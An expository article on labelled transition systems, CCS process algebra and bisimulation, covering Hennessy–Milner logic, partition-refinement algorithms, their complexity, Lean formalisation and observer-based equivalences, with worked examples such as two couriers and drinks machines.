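# Comparing Agents by Their Behaviour: Labelled Transition Systems, Bisimulation and the Limits of Behavioural Equivalence

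## How can an agent be written as a labelled transition system?

A labelled transition system (LTS) is a mathematical model of something that acts in separate steps. It consists of states and named actions that lead from one state to another. Computer scientists developed it for concurrency theory, the study of systems whose parts run at the same time and interact, and they use it to describe vending machines, network protocols and operating systems. In this theory, anything that acts on its surroundings and reacts to them can count as an agent. Computer scientists also developed process algebra, a family of formal languages for building large systems out of small ones, and many behavioural equivalences, which are exact definitions of what it means for two agents to behave alike. The best known is bisimilarity. Later researchers applied these definitions to agents with beliefs, plans and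 goals. This raises the question of whether two agents that behave alike can still have different goals, which hardly comes up for vending machines.

### States, actions and transitions

The older way to describe a program is as a function from inputs to outputs. Aceto, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues (2005) point out in their course notes, *Reactive Systems*, that this does not suit an operating system or the control program of a nuclear reactor. These programs are meant to keep running, and their continuing interaction with their surroundings is what matters.

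Even for programs that finish, the function they compute leaves out the intermediate steps, which matter when something else can intervene. The British computer scientist Robin Milner illustrated this with two short programs. One sets a variable x to 1 and then adds 1 to it; the other sets x to 2. Run alone, both end with x equal to 2, so they compute the same function. If each runs alongside a third program that sets x to 3, the second program can end with x at 2 or 3. The first can also end with x at 4, because the third program may set x to 3 between the first program's two steps.

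A labelled transition system (LTS) is a triple (S, Act, →), where S is a set of states, Act is a set of actions, and → is a subset of S × Act × S that records the steps the system can take. If (s, a, t) belongs to →, written s –a→ t, then in state s the system can do a and end up in state t. Pous and Sangiorgi (2019), in *Bisimulation and Coinduction Enhancements*, describe an LTS as essentially a directed graph with labels on its edges. The textbook chapter *Actions, behaviour, equivalence and abstraction* adds a starting state and a set of states in which the system has terminated successfully. An LTS resembles the finite automata of language theory, but it may have infinitely many states and need not have accepting states. States that can't be reached from the starting state don't affect behaviour.

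The same chapter treats an action as an observable event with no separate beginning and end, such as a letter dropping into a mailbox. A model of a simple alarm clock needs three actions: set, reset and alarm. The model omits everything else about the clock, such as its gears or circuit board, unless it affects which of the three actions can happen next.

### The notation of CCS

Drawing a large graph state by state is hopeless, so process algebra generates the graph from an expression. Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) is the standard example. Each expression is itself a state, and a rule for each operator fixes which transitions leave it. With E and F standing for any expressions, the operators are these:

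- 0 is the system that does nothing. No transition leaves it, and authors usually drop it from the end of an expression, so that a is short for a.0.
- Prefix, a.E, does a and then continues as E.
- Choice, E + F, can take any first step of E or any first step of F. Whichever side moves, the other disappears.
- Parallel composition, E | F, puts two systems side by side. Either can move while the other stays put, or the two can move together in a handshake.
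- Restriction, E \ L, forbids the actions in the set L, and their complements, to anyone outside E. Handshakes inside E can still use them.
- Recursion lets an expression mention its own name. Tick = tick.Tick is a clock that ticks for ever.

To model a handshake, CCS gives every action a a complement, written ā. One can think of a as receiving on a channel and ā as sending on it. If E can do a and F can do ā, then E | F can do both at once in a joint step labelled τ, a silent internal move that an observer cannot see. Aceto and colleagues explain that the step is labelled τ because Milner wanted communication between exactly two parties, and a third system could have joined in if the step had kept a visible name.

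A semaphore, a lock that programs acquire and release, can be defined recursively as Sem = get.put.Sem, an example Pous and Sangiorgi take from Milner. Two semaphores in parallel, written Sem | Sem, have four states, since each is either free or taken. A single lock with two places needs only three states, one for each number of places in use. The graphs differ in size, but a user who can only get and put would have no reason to care which one is installed. Behavioural equivalences define precisely when two systems are interchangeable in this way.

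### Two couriers

Imagine a courier who leaves a depot and then delivers a parcel at one of two addresses. The action go is the departure, a is delivery at the first address and b is delivery at the second. Here are two couriers:

P = go.(a + b)

Q = go.a + go.b

In the graph of P, one transition labelled go leads from P to the state a + b, and from there one transition labelled a and one labelled b both lead to 0. P therefore has three states and three transitions. In the graph of Q, two transitions labelled go leave Q, one to a state where only a is possible and the other to a state where only b is. A single transition leads from each of these states to 0, so Q has four states and four transitions. After leaving the depot, P can still go to either destination, whereas Q can go only to the one determined by the go transition it took.

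One way to compare the two couriers is to list what each can do. A trace is a finite sequence of visible actions that a system can perform from its starting state, and two systems are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces. P and Q are trace equivalent because both have the same four traces: the empty trace, go, go followed by a, and go followed by b.

Trace equivalence is enough for some purposes. If two couriers have the same traces, then either both can deliver before departing or neither can. But according to *Actions, behaviour, equivalence and abstraction*, trace equivalence corresponds to watching actions happen without interacting with them, and an observer who only watches cannot tell whether the system has stopped for good or is about to do something more.

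### Adding the environment

In CCS, the environment of an agent is another system. For example, a client that releases the courier and then accepts a delivery only at the first address is written C = ḡō.ā, where the bars mark the complements of go and a. To make the courier P and the client interact only with each other, we put them in parallel and restrict all three actions, which gives (P | C) \ {go, a, b}.

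With P, the courier and the client first handshake on go, which leaves the courier at a + b and the client at ā. They then handshake on a, after which both have finished. No other run is possible.

With Q, the first handshake has two possible outcomes. If the courier takes the go transition that leads to a, delivery follows as before. If it takes the other go transition, the courier can do only b and the client can do only ā. Because these actions are not complements and restriction prevents either party from acting alone, the system can do nothing further, which is called a deadlock.

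Aceto and colleagues make the same argument with two drinks machines. After taking a coin, the first lets the customer choose between coffee and tea. The second moves either to a state where it can serve only coffee or to one where it can serve only tea. The two machines have identical traces, but a customer who drinks only coffee can always get it from the first, and may pay the second and be offered only tea. For this reason, process theorists reject a.(E + F) = a.E + a.F as a law of behaviour, although it holds in the theory of regular languages. P and Q are the two sides of that equation.

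### Who makes the choice?

The plus sign appears in both couriers, but it does not specify who chooses. In P, the environment can choose after departure by accepting one delivery and refusing the other. In Q, the environment can only accept go at the start and cannot select which go occurs, so the courier, or at least something on its side of the interaction, makes the choice.

In an intermediate case, the client C′ = ḡō.(ā + b̄) would accept a parcel at either address. Even with P, both handshakes are then possible, and the model does not determine which one occurs.

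Determinism captures part of this distinction. A state is nondeterministic if two transitions with the same label lead from it to different states, and a system is deterministic if it can't reach any nondeterministic state. P is deterministic even though it contains a choice, because the two branches have different labels. Q is nondeterministic at its first step. Someone who knows the graph of a deterministic system and has seen the trace so far knows the current state, but someone who knows Q's graph and has seen it do *go* can't tell which of two states Q is in.

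The relation → specifies which steps are possible without assigning them probabilities, so a nondeterministic model need not describe anything random. *Actions, behaviour, equivalence and abstraction* gives two reasons for using nondeterminism. A designer may want to leave a detail to whoever builds the system, or a modeller may know the detail and judge it not worth including. For example, an alarm clock that rings exactly 714 times before stopping is easier to describe as one that, after each ring, may or may not ring again. Milner's example was the weather. Temperature affects a processor's speed, and so whether a timeout comes too late, but nobody wants to include the weather in a model of a computer. Concurrency is another source of nondeterminism, because when several processes compete for the same resource, the same input can usually lead to several different states (Amadio, 2025,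 *Operational methods in semantics*).

Q has the same LTS whether the courier flips a coin, follows a fixed timetable that the model omits, or prefers one address for reasons of their own.

### The choice of action names

Whether a system is deterministic can therefore depend on how the modeller names its actions. If the courier in Q leaves by the north gate for one address and by the south gate for the other, the modeller can name the two departures north and south, which gives north.a + south.b. This system is deterministic, and a client at the gates can choose the address by choosing the gate. The courier is the same as before, but the modeller now distinguishes two departures that were both named go in the earlier description.

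The choice of action names can also erase differences between agents. If the client cares only that a parcel arrives, a single action, drop, can replace both a and b. P then becomes go.(drop + drop) and Q becomes go.drop + go.drop. In both, go leads to a state where drop is the only possible action. The difference between deciding early and deciding late disappears because the model no longer records the choice between a and b.

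Restriction changes what is observable in a different way. The actions go and a are events to the client, but to a third party looking at (P | C) \ {go, a, b}, the whole delivery is two silent steps. Aceto and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who turns coffee into publications and has a private coffee machine. Coins and coffee pass between the scientist and the machine as silent steps, and the rest of the world sees only an endless series of publications. Equivalences differ on whether silent steps count when comparing two systems.

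Whether two agents count as behaving alike depends on Act, the set of action names chosen beforehand. If Act has no name for hesitation, energy use or the route taken, no equivalence defined on the LTS can distinguish agents that differ only in that respect.

### From Moore's experiments to Park's bisimulation

The idea of judging a machine by its external behaviour is older than process algebra. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward F. Moore published "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines". In it, an experimenter tries to work out what is inside a sealed machine with finitely many states by feeding in inputs and reading the outputs. Two states are indistinguishable if no sequence of inputs makes their outputs differ, and merging such states gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour. Moore also found a machine in which every pair of states can be told apart by some experiment,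 but no single experiment reveals which state the machine started in, because the inputs change the state and can destroy the evidence.

Moore's machines responded to an experimenter but had no general way to interact with one another. In a September 2003 interview with Martin Berger, Milner recalled finding automata theory inadequate because it had not said "what it was for two automata to interact with each other". Milner had come to the subject from program verification. One program he tried to verify, written in Fortran by a chemist, packed several matrices into one large array, which raised the problem of how a concrete representation can stand for something more abstract. His interest in that problem led to a 1971 paper on simulation between programs. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) reports that Davide Sangiorgi, a historian of the field and Milner's former doctoral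 student, regards simulation as a necessary step towards bisimulation.

Milner first tried to give interacting processes a meaning in domain theory, the mathematics that Dana Scott had devised for sequential programs, but the resulting equivalences were too coarse or too fine. He then turned to labelled transition systems. Robert Keller had already used them, Gordon Plotkin was defining programming languages by the steps their programs take, and Carl Adam Petri had earlier represented communication as a transition that two systems share. Milner told Berger that the new element was treating the label as the vehicle of interaction, and doing so algebraically. His book on CCS appeared in 1980.

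Milner's book defined equivalence in stages: two processes were equivalent if they matched for one step, for two steps, and so on for every number n. In about 1981, David Park read the book while staying at Milner's house on sabbatical and told him that something was wrong with the definition. Park proposed replacing the stages with a single relation between states that every matching step preserves. He suggested calling it "mimicry", but Milner preferred "bisimulation". *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011) shows that modal logicians and set theorists discovered the same notion at roughly the same time. Bisimulation is stricter than trace equivalence, and the two couriers are not equivalent under it.

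## When are two agents bisimilar, and how is it checked?

Under Park's definition, two states are equivalent if each can match every step of the other, and the states they reach can go on matching in the same way. A relation R between the states of an LTS is a strong bisimulation if every pair (s, t) in R meets two conditions:

- for every transition s –a→ s′ there is a transition t –a→ t′ with (s′, t′) in R;
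- for every transition t –a→ t′ there is a transition s –a→ s′ with (s′, t′) in R.

Two states s and t are bisimilar, written s ∼ t, if some bisimulation contains the pair (s, t). To compare two agents, we place their graphs side by side as a single LTS and ask whether the two starting states are bisimilar. The relation ∼ is called strong bisimilarity, meaning that it treats a silent step τ like any other action.

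Take X = a.b.X and Y = a.b.a.b.Y. Both alternate a and b for ever, but Y's loop is twice as long. The graph of X has two states, X and X₁ = b.X. The graph of Y has four: Y, Y₁ = b.a.b.Y, Y₂ = a.b.Y and Y₃ = b.Y. The following relation is a bisimulation:

R = {(X, Y), (X₁, Y₁), (X, Y₂), (X₁, Y₃)}

From (X, Y), the only action either agent can take is a, which leads to (X₁, Y₁). From there b leads to (X, Y₂), then a leads to (X₁, Y₃), and b leads back to (X, Y). All of these pairs are in R, so X and Y are bisimilar.

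### The largest bisimulation

Many relations satisfy the two conditions, including the empty relation, which contains no pair that could fail them, and the relation that pairs every state with itself. Amadio also shows that the inverse of a bisimulation, the composition of two bisimulations and the union of any number of them are bisimulations. The union of all bisimulations is therefore the largest one, called bisimilarity. These facts also make bisimilarity an equivalence relation.

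The intersection of two bisimulations may not be a bisimulation. Suppose state 1 has a-transitions to 2 and 3, state x has a-transitions to y and z, and there are no other transitions. One bisimulation pairs 1 with x, 2 with y and 3 with z, and another pairs 1 with x, 2 with z and 3 with y. Their intersection contains only the pair (1, x), which is not a bisimulation because it doesn't pair the states that 1 and x reach by a.

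The definition can look circular, because whether X and Y are bisimilar depends on whether X₁ and Y₁ are, which in turn depends on X and Y. Fixed points make the definition precise. For any relation R, let F(R) be the set of pairs of states that can match each other's moves so that each pair of resulting states is in R. Then R is a bisimulation exactly when R is contained in F(R), and bisimilarity is the greatest relation with R = F(R). The least such relation would be wrong for systems that never stop, because it contains only pairs for which every chain of matching moves ends, and so would not even relate X to itself.

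### The attacker and the defender

Bisimilarity can also be described as a game in which an attacker tries to show that two states differ and a defender tries to show that they do not. In each round, the attacker chooses one of the two current states and makes a transition from it. The defender must answer with a transition from the other state that has the same label, and the next round starts from the two states they have reached. A player who cannot move loses, and the defender wins if the game never ends. Two states are bisimilar exactly when the defender has a winning strategy, because a bisimulation is a set of pairs of states from which the defender can answer any move and reach a pair that is also in the set.

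The attacker wins on the two couriers, P = go.(a + b) and Q = go.a + go.b. The attacker first plays go in P, which leads to a + b. The defender must play go in Q, which leads to either a or b. The attacker then plays b from a + b if the defender is at a, or a if the defender is at b, and in either case the defender cannot match the move.

The attacker moved only in P in that attack, but other attacks require switching systems. Compare go.a with go.a + go, a courier who may leave the depot with nothing to deliver. The attacker plays the go that leads to 0, and the defender can only answer by moving from go.a to a. The attacker then switches to the defender's system and plays a, which 0 cannot match. If the attacker had to stay in one system, whichever it was, the defender could always reply. Each courier can therefore simulate the other, yet they are not bisimilar.

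### Describing the difference in a formula

A winning attack can be turned into a formula that is true of one system and false of the other. Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner introduced a modal logic for this purpose in 1980. Its formulas describe states, and they have these forms:

- true holds of every state, and false holds of none.
- φ ∧ ψ means that both φ and ψ hold, and φ ∨ ψ that at least one does.
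- ⟨a⟩φ holds of a state if at least one a transition leads from it to a state where φ holds.
- [a]φ holds of a state if every a transition from it leads to a state where φ holds. If there is no such transition it holds trivially, so [a]false means that a is impossible.

The formula ⟨go⟩(⟨a⟩true ∧ ⟨b⟩true) means that the courier can leave the depot and reach a state where both deliveries are possible. It is true of P, which reaches a + b. It is false of Q, because one of the states Q can reach has no b transition and the other has no a transition. The first diamond, ⟨go⟩, corresponds to the attacker's opening move in P, and the conjunction covers the defender's two replies. A trace corresponds to a formula built only from diamonds and true, such as ⟨go⟩⟨a⟩true or ⟨go⟩⟨b⟩true, and both of these are true of both couriers.

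There are also formulas true of Q only, such as ⟨go⟩[b]false, which means the courier can leave in a way that rules out the second address. Exchanging true with false, ∧ with ∨ and diamonds with boxes negates any formula, so the negation of this one, [go]⟨b⟩true, is true of P only.

By the Hennessy–Milner theorem, two states of an image-finite LTS are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same formulas. An LTS is image-finite if each state has only finitely many successors for each action, though the LTS as a whole may be infinite.

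One direction needs no such condition. Suppose s and t are bisimilar and s satisfies some formula. We show by induction on the formula's structure that t satisfies it too. The interesting case is ⟨a⟩φ. If s satisfies ⟨a⟩φ, it has an a-transition to some s′ that satisfies φ. Since s and t are bisimilar, t has an a-transition to some t′ bisimilar to s′. By the induction hypothesis, t′ satisfies φ, so t satisfies ⟨a⟩φ.

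For the other direction, we show that the relation "satisfies the same formulas" is itself a bisimulation. Suppose s and t satisfy the same formulas and s –a→ s′, but t cannot match the move. Let t₁, …, tₙ be all the states t can reach by one a-transition. None of them satisfies the same formulas as s′, so for each tᵢ we can choose a formula φᵢ that is true of s′ and false of tᵢ. Then ⟨a⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) is true of s and false of t, which contradicts the assumption. If t has no a-transition, ⟨a⟩true distinguishes s from t. The proof needs image-finiteness because a formula can contain only finite conjunctions.

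An example adapted from Amadio shows why the theorem needs this condition. Let A be a system that can choose any whole number k at the start, do b exactly k times and then stop. Let B be the same system with the extra option of doing b for ever. If the attacker moves B into the endless loop, A can only respond by choosing some finite k. After enough further steps A stops while B continues, so the attacker wins and the systems are not bisimilar. But no formula distinguishes them, because a formula with n nested modalities describes only the first n steps, and A can always choose a number larger than n. If the logic allowed infinite conjunctions, one formula could distinguish them, and the theorem would hold for every LTS.

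A and B are equivalent under Milner's earlier definition, because they match for n steps for every n, but not under Park's. In an image-finite system the two definitions agree, by a pigeonhole argument. Suppose s and t match for n steps for every n, and s –a→ s′. For each n, some a-successor of t matches s′ for n steps. If t has finitely many a-successors, at least one of them matches s′ for n steps for infinitely many values of n, and therefore for every n.

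### Partition refinement

Finding a winning attack by hand is easy for couriers but not for a protocol with a million states. Most tools use partition refinement, which starts by assuming that all states are equivalent and putting them in one block. It splits a block if, for some action a and some block B, some states in the block can reach B by an a-transition and the others cannot. When no block needs splitting, the partition is stable, and two states are bisimilar exactly when they are in the same block.

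Together the couriers have six states, since both end in 0. Partition refinement handles them as follows:

1. At the start there is one block, {P, Q, a + b, a, b, 0}.
2. In the first round, states separate if they offer different actions. P and Q can both do go and nothing else, so they stay together. The state a + b can do a and b, the state a can do only a, the state b can do only b, and 0 can do nothing. The blocks are {P, Q}, {a + b}, {a}, {b} and {0}.
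3. In the second round, P can reach the block {a + b} by go, and Q cannot. The block {P, Q} splits, every state is now alone, and the procedure stops.

The procedure stops after one round on X and Y. X, Y and Y₂ can do only a, so they form one block, and X₁, Y₁ and Y₃ can do only b, so they form another. Every a transition leads from the first block to the second, and every b transition leads back, so neither block needs splitting.

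The couriers separate in the second round, the attack on them takes two rounds, and the formula that distinguishes them has two levels of diamonds. In general, the least depth of a distinguishing formula equals the number of the round in which the states separate. *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable* (2023) uses this link to find formulas of least depth efficiently. Finding a formula of least total size, which might make a better explanation for an engineer, is NP-hard.

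### What the check costs

Let n be the number of states and m the number of transitions. The algorithm in Paris Kanellakis and Scott Smolka's *CCS expressions, finite state processes, and three problems of equivalence* (1990) takes time proportional to mn in the worst case. Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan had reduced this to m log n in 1987. With a million states and ten million transitions, mn is 10 trillion, while m log₂ n is about 200 million.

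The saving comes from leaving the largest part of a block in place when the block splits, and moving only the states in the smaller parts. Each state that moves ends up in a block at most half the size of the old one, so no state can move more than log₂ n times. Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022), in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*, proved that any partition refinement algorithm needs time of the order of (m + n) log n in the worst case, so Paige and Tarjan's method is about as fast as partition refinement can be. A faster algorithm would need a different idea. For deterministic systems with a single action and labelled states, Paige, Tarjan and Robert Bonic found a linear-time algorithm that compares repeating patterns around the cycles of the graph.

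Trace equivalence is less demanding than bisimilarity but much harder to check. *On the Complexity of Deciding Behavioural Equivalences and Preorders* (Hüttel and Shukla, 1996) surveys the known results for finite systems. Bisimilarity and the other relations defined by matching single steps can be checked in polynomial time. Checking trace equivalence and the others defined through whole sequences of actions is PSPACE-complete. These problems are among the hardest solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in that class.

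Checking bisimilarity generally takes less computation than checking trace equivalence because it only requires comparing pairs of states, of which there are at most n². After a given trace, a nondeterministic system may be in any one of several states, and the standard method for comparing traces keeps track of the whole set. A system with 100 states has about 10³⁰ such sets. Bisimilar systems always have the same traces, so an engineer who needs only trace equivalence can check bisimilarity first and stop if the check succeeds. If it fails, as it does for the couriers, the traces may still be the same.

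The contrast is sharper for infinite systems. Hüttel and Shukla report that for two classes of infinite-state processes, BPA and BPP, an algorithm can decide bisimilarity, but no algorithm can decide any of the coarser equivalences in their survey.

### The smallest bisimilar system

The final blocks also give a smaller version of the system, called the quotient. Each block becomes a single state, and block B has an a-transition to block C if some state in B has an a-transition to a state in C. If one state in B has such a transition, they all do. Each original state is bisimilar to its block, since pairing every state with its block gives a bisimulation.

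The quotient of Y has two states and is a copy of X. In Sem | Sem, the state where only the first semaphore is taken is bisimilar to the state where only the second is taken. Merging them gives the three-state lock with two places. The couriers P and Q are each their own quotient, so neither has a smaller bisimilar version.

If we leave out unreachable states, no bisimilar system can be smaller than the quotient. Any such system must contain a match for every reachable block, and one state cannot match two different blocks, because those blocks would then be bisimilar. The quotient extends Moore's idea of merging indistinguishable states to systems that may be nondeterministic.

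We can also make the system larger. The unravelling of a system is a tree with one node for each path from the starting state. Blumensath and Wolf (2019) note in *Bisimulation Invariant Monadic-Second Order Logic in the Finite* that every system is bisimilar to its unravelling. The unravelling of X is an infinite chain in which a and b alternate. We therefore can't tell from bisimilarity how many states an agent has, or even whether the number is finite.

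### Agents with deterministic policies

For deterministic systems, bisimilarity and trace equivalence coincide. The course notes *Testing of Reactive Systems* contain a short proof. Bisimilar systems always have the same traces, since the defender can match any sequence of actions one step at a time. For the converse, let p and q be deterministic systems with the same traces. After a trace σ, p can be in only one state, p(σ), and q in only one state, q(σ). Let R be the set of all pairs (p(σ), q(σ)), where σ ranges over their traces.

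To check that R is a bisimulation, suppose p(σ) can do a and reach p′. Then σ followed by a is a trace of p, and hence also of q. Since q(σ) is the only state q can be in after σ, q(σ) must be able to do a and reach some q′. The states p′ and q′ are reached after the same longer trace, so (p′, q′) is in R. The same argument works with p and q exchanged. The empty trace puts the starting states in R, so p and q are bisimilar. The argument fails for Q, because Q could be in either of two states after go.

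All the equivalences between trace equivalence and bisimilarity therefore also coincide on deterministic systems, so a single run of partition refinement checks them all efficiently.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or a probability for each action, from its history so far. It is deterministic if the history determines the action. If we model an agent with a deterministic policy as an LTS whose labels include everything the agent observes and does, the history also determines the state, so the LTS is deterministic. Two such agents are then bisimilar if they have the same set of traces. For example, a program that looks up every action in an enormous table is bisimilar to one that calculates each action afresh if both respond in the same way to every possible history.

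The labels must include the observations. For example, a courier who receives one of two orders before leaving and always obeys it can be modelled as order₁.go.a + order₂.go.b, which is deterministic. If the modeller leaves out the orders, the model becomes Q, which is nondeterministic. The result also requires all the traces, including the agent's responses to situations that have never arisen, which no log of past behaviour contains, however long it is.

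### Which properties do bisimilar agents share?

The formulas of Hennessy–Milner logic look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so no single one of them can express that a system never deadlocks. The modal μ-calculus adds fixed points to the logic for this purpose. Write ⟨–⟩ and [–] for "some transition" and "every transition", whatever the label. Then absence of deadlock is the formula

νZ.(⟨–⟩true ∧ [–]Z)

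Here ν denotes the largest set of states Z in which every state has at least one transition and all its transitions stay inside Z. The operator μ denotes the smallest set instead and is used to express what must eventually happen. For example, μZ.(⟨a⟩true ∨ (⟨–⟩true ∧ [–]Z)) means that every path eventually reaches a state where a is possible.

Bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas of the μ-calculus, even if they are not image-finite. An engineer who wants to verify a large system can therefore check the formula on its quotient. For finite systems, one formula can even capture the whole behaviour. Amadio shows how to write, for any state of a finite LTS, a finite formula that is true of exactly the states bisimilar to it. For X the formula comes from two equations, one for each state:

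Z₁ = ⟨a⟩Z₂ ∧ [a]Z₂ ∧ [b]false

Z₂ = ⟨b⟩Z₁ ∧ [b]Z₁ ∧ [a]false

The first equation describes a state that can do a, cannot do b, and always reaches a Z₂ state by doing a. The second does the same with a and b exchanged. The greatest solution for Z₁ contains X, Y and Y₂.

Bisimilar agents can have graphs with different properties. The clock Tick = tick.Tick has a single state with a transition back to itself. The clock Tock = tick.tick.Tock has two states and no such loop, yet the two clocks are bisimilar. Monadic second-order logic (MSO), which can quantify over states and sets of states, can express that such a loop exists. As Colcombet, Doumane and Kuperberg (2025) point out in *Tree Algebras and Bisimulation-Invariant MSO on Finite Graphs*, the μ-calculus cannot. It also cannot count how many bisimilar states an action leads to.

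David Janin and Igor Walukiewicz proved in 1996 that these are the only MSO properties the μ-calculus cannot express. A property of transition systems is expressible in the μ-calculus if and only if it is expressible in MSO and, whenever it holds for one system, it also holds for every bisimilar system.

For almost three decades, no one knew whether the theorem still held when restricted to finite systems. The original proof unravels systems into trees, and the unravelling of a finite system is usually infinite, so the proof does not work for a property that bisimilar finite systems share but bisimilar infinite ones might not. Blumensath and Wolf proved the finite version for some restricted classes of graphs, and Colcombet and colleagues proved it for all finite transition systems by translating the problem into algebra.

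### The theory in Lean

Computers have now checked proofs of much of the basic theory. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small trusted program verifies each step. CSLib is a shared library of computer science written in Lean. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026) describes its core, which includes labelled transition systems, CCS and several behavioural equivalences. The library contains verified proofs that the union of two bisimulations is a bisimulation, that bisimilarity is strictly finer than trace equivalence, and that bisimilar CCS processes remain bisimilar inside any larger CCS process. It also justifies a common shortcut called "bisimulation up to", which lets a proof stop following a pair of states once it reaches two already known to be bisimilar.

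*Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library* (Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker, 2026) adds the logic and the Hennessy–Milner theorem to the library. The theorem is proved for any image-finite LTS, whatever its states and labels, so it applies to automata as well as to CCS. Lean's automation handled nearly all of the induction showing that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. The converse took more work, although it follows the standard argument with the formulas φ₁, …, φₙ. Its proof shows that a distinguishing formula exists but gives no procedure for computing one, so it does not replace an algorithm such as partition refinement.

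*Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, October 2026) rebuilt this logic as a special case of a general framework for modal logics. It kept the Hennessy–Milner theorem and cut the code specific to the logic by 67%. Montesi and colleagues had listed fixed-point operators, which the μ-calculus needs, as future work.

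## Which differences can an outside observer detect by experiment?

Partition refinement needs a system's transition graph, but an outside observer has only the running system. Which differences they can detect depends on what they may do to it. Most of the equivalences between trace equivalence and bisimilarity correspond to an observer with a particular set of permitted actions. Van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (1990) arranges eleven equivalences in a hierarchy, and a longer version covers fifteen. "Linear time" equivalences compare sequences of actions, while "branching time" equivalences also take account of when a system makes its choices. Van Glabbeek does not look for one correct equivalence, because the aspects of behaviour that matter depend on where a system will run and what its users want from it.

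### A black box with a display

Van Glabbeek describes each observer using an imaginary machine. In the simplest, the system runs inside a black box with a display that shows the name of the current action. The observer writes down the names but can't influence the system's path. If the system stops, the last name stays on the display, so the observer can't tell a stopped system from one that is still busy with its last action. This observer can detect only differences in traces.

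Now suppose the display goes blank when the system can do nothing more. The observer can then also record completed traces, which are traces that end in a state with no transitions. Completed traces distinguish go.a from go.a + go, which models the courier who may leave the depot with nothing to deliver. Both systems have the same traces, but only go.a + go can stop after go.

Completed traces do not separate the two original couriers, P = go.(a + b) and Q = go.a + go.b, since both always finish with one delivery. To separate them, the observer has to interfere, so Van Glabbeek adds a switch for each action that lets the observer block it or leave it free. If the observer blocks every action the system could do next, the system halts and the display goes blank. The observer then records a failure pair (σ, X), meaning that after the trace σ the system did nothing although every action in X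 was free. X is called a refusal set, and two systems are failures equivalent if they have the same failure pairs.

The pair (go, {a}) belongs to Q because, after go, Q may have left for the second address, where a is impossible. It does not belong to P, because go always takes P to a + b, where a is possible. The client who deadlocked with Q in the first section was carrying out this experiment.

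Failures are the basis of CSP, a process algebra that Tony Hoare developed at about the same time as Milner developed CCS. *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics* (De Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) quotes Hoare's comparison of the two. He says that CCS equates systems only where that seems absolutely essential, whereas CSP equates as many as it can.

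On this machine the first refusal ends the run. An observer who can change the switches and carry on will detect more. Take these two systems:

K = a.(b + c.d) + a.(f + c.e)

L = a.(b + c.e) + a.(f + c.d)

K and L have the same failure pairs, but an observer can tell them apart by letting a happen and then freeing only f. If nothing happens, the observer also frees c. After c, K can do only d, while L can do only e. Van Glabbeek calls the equivalence based on such experiments failure trace equivalence.

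Another machine has a lamp for each action, which lights up when the system has halted and could do that action if the observer unblocked it. The lamps separate a.b + a.c from a.b + a.c + a.(b + c), because only the larger system can light the lamps for b and c together. Switches alone can't separate them, because the state b refuses everything that the state b + c refuses, so the extra branch adds no new refusals.

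### Tests written as processes

De Nicola and Hennessy (1984), in *Testing Equivalences for Processes*, arrived at almost the same equivalence as Hoare without using displays or switches. Their observer is a CCS process that can perform an extra action ω to report success. To apply a test o to a system p, we put the two in parallel and let them interact until they can do nothing more. *Process Behaviour* (2010) compares this to running the system to completion in a test harness, and notes that it gives the observer little control.

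Since the system may be nondeterministic, the same test can have several possible runs. De Nicola and Hennessy therefore define two ways of passing:

- p may satisfy o if at least one run reaches a state where ω is possible;
- p must satisfy o if every run does.

Adding ω to the client from the first section gives the test ḡō.ā.ω. P must satisfy this test. Q may satisfy it but can also deadlock, so it is false that Q must satisfy it. Two systems are testing equivalent if they may satisfy the same tests and must satisfy the same tests.

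The may half of this definition amounts to trace equivalence. The must half amounts to failures equivalence, at least for systems with finitely many choices in each state and no silent steps of their own. De Nicola and Hennessy show that the must half needs only tests that follow one chosen trace and then offer a finite set of actions. At every step before the end of the trace, such a test can also move silently to success, so a system does not fail merely because it cannot follow the trace. It fails only if it completes the trace and then refuses every action on offer. The trace and the set of refused actions form a failure pair.

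Rensink and Vogler (2005), in *Fair Testing*, call the framework a widely acknowledged, realistic scenario for testing systems. They are less happy that it counts a run as a failure if the run continues silently forever without success.

Testing equivalence is realistic but computationally hard to check. The problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for trace equivalence. In *Testing Equivalence as a Bisimulation Equivalence*, Cleaveland and Hennessy nevertheless give a practical method. It converts each system into a deterministic one whose states are the sets of original states used in comparing traces. It then labels each new state with the smallest sets of next actions that its members offer, and runs an ordinary bisimulation check that also compares the labels. They found that the number of new states caused little trouble on their examples.

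### Copying the machine

The next three systems differ only in how early they settle what comes last:

U = a.b.c + a.b.d

V = a.(b.c + b.d)

W = a.(b.c + b.d) + a.b.c

U and V are failures equivalent. After a, both offer only b, and after a and then b, each offers either only c or only d.

An observer who can copy a running system can tell U and V apart. The observer lets a happen, makes two copies and lets each copy do b. With V, one copy may then do c and the other d. With U, both copies must do c or both must do d, because the a step already determined which would follow. Ulidowski, in *Equivalences on Observable Processes*, works through a close variant of this example, which shows that the moment of copying matters. If the observer copies U before a, one copy may do a, b, c and the other a, b, d, just as with V.

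Van Glabbeek notes that an undo button would work as well as a duplicator. The observer lets V do a, b and c, uses the button to return to the state after a, and tries again until d appears.

Copying without seeing refusals gives simulation equivalence, in which each system can simulate the other. That does not separate go.a from go.a + go. Adding refusals or lamps gives ready simulation. A relation R between states is a ready simulation if every pair (s, t) in R meets two conditions:

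- for every transition s –a→ s′ there is a transition t –a→ t′ with (s′, t′) in R;
- s and t offer exactly the same next actions.

Two systems are ready-simulation equivalent if some ready simulation relates the first to the second and another relates the second to the first. The two relations need not be inverses of each other. In the game between attacker and defender, the attacker must stay in one system throughout, but wins at once if the two current states offer different sets of actions.

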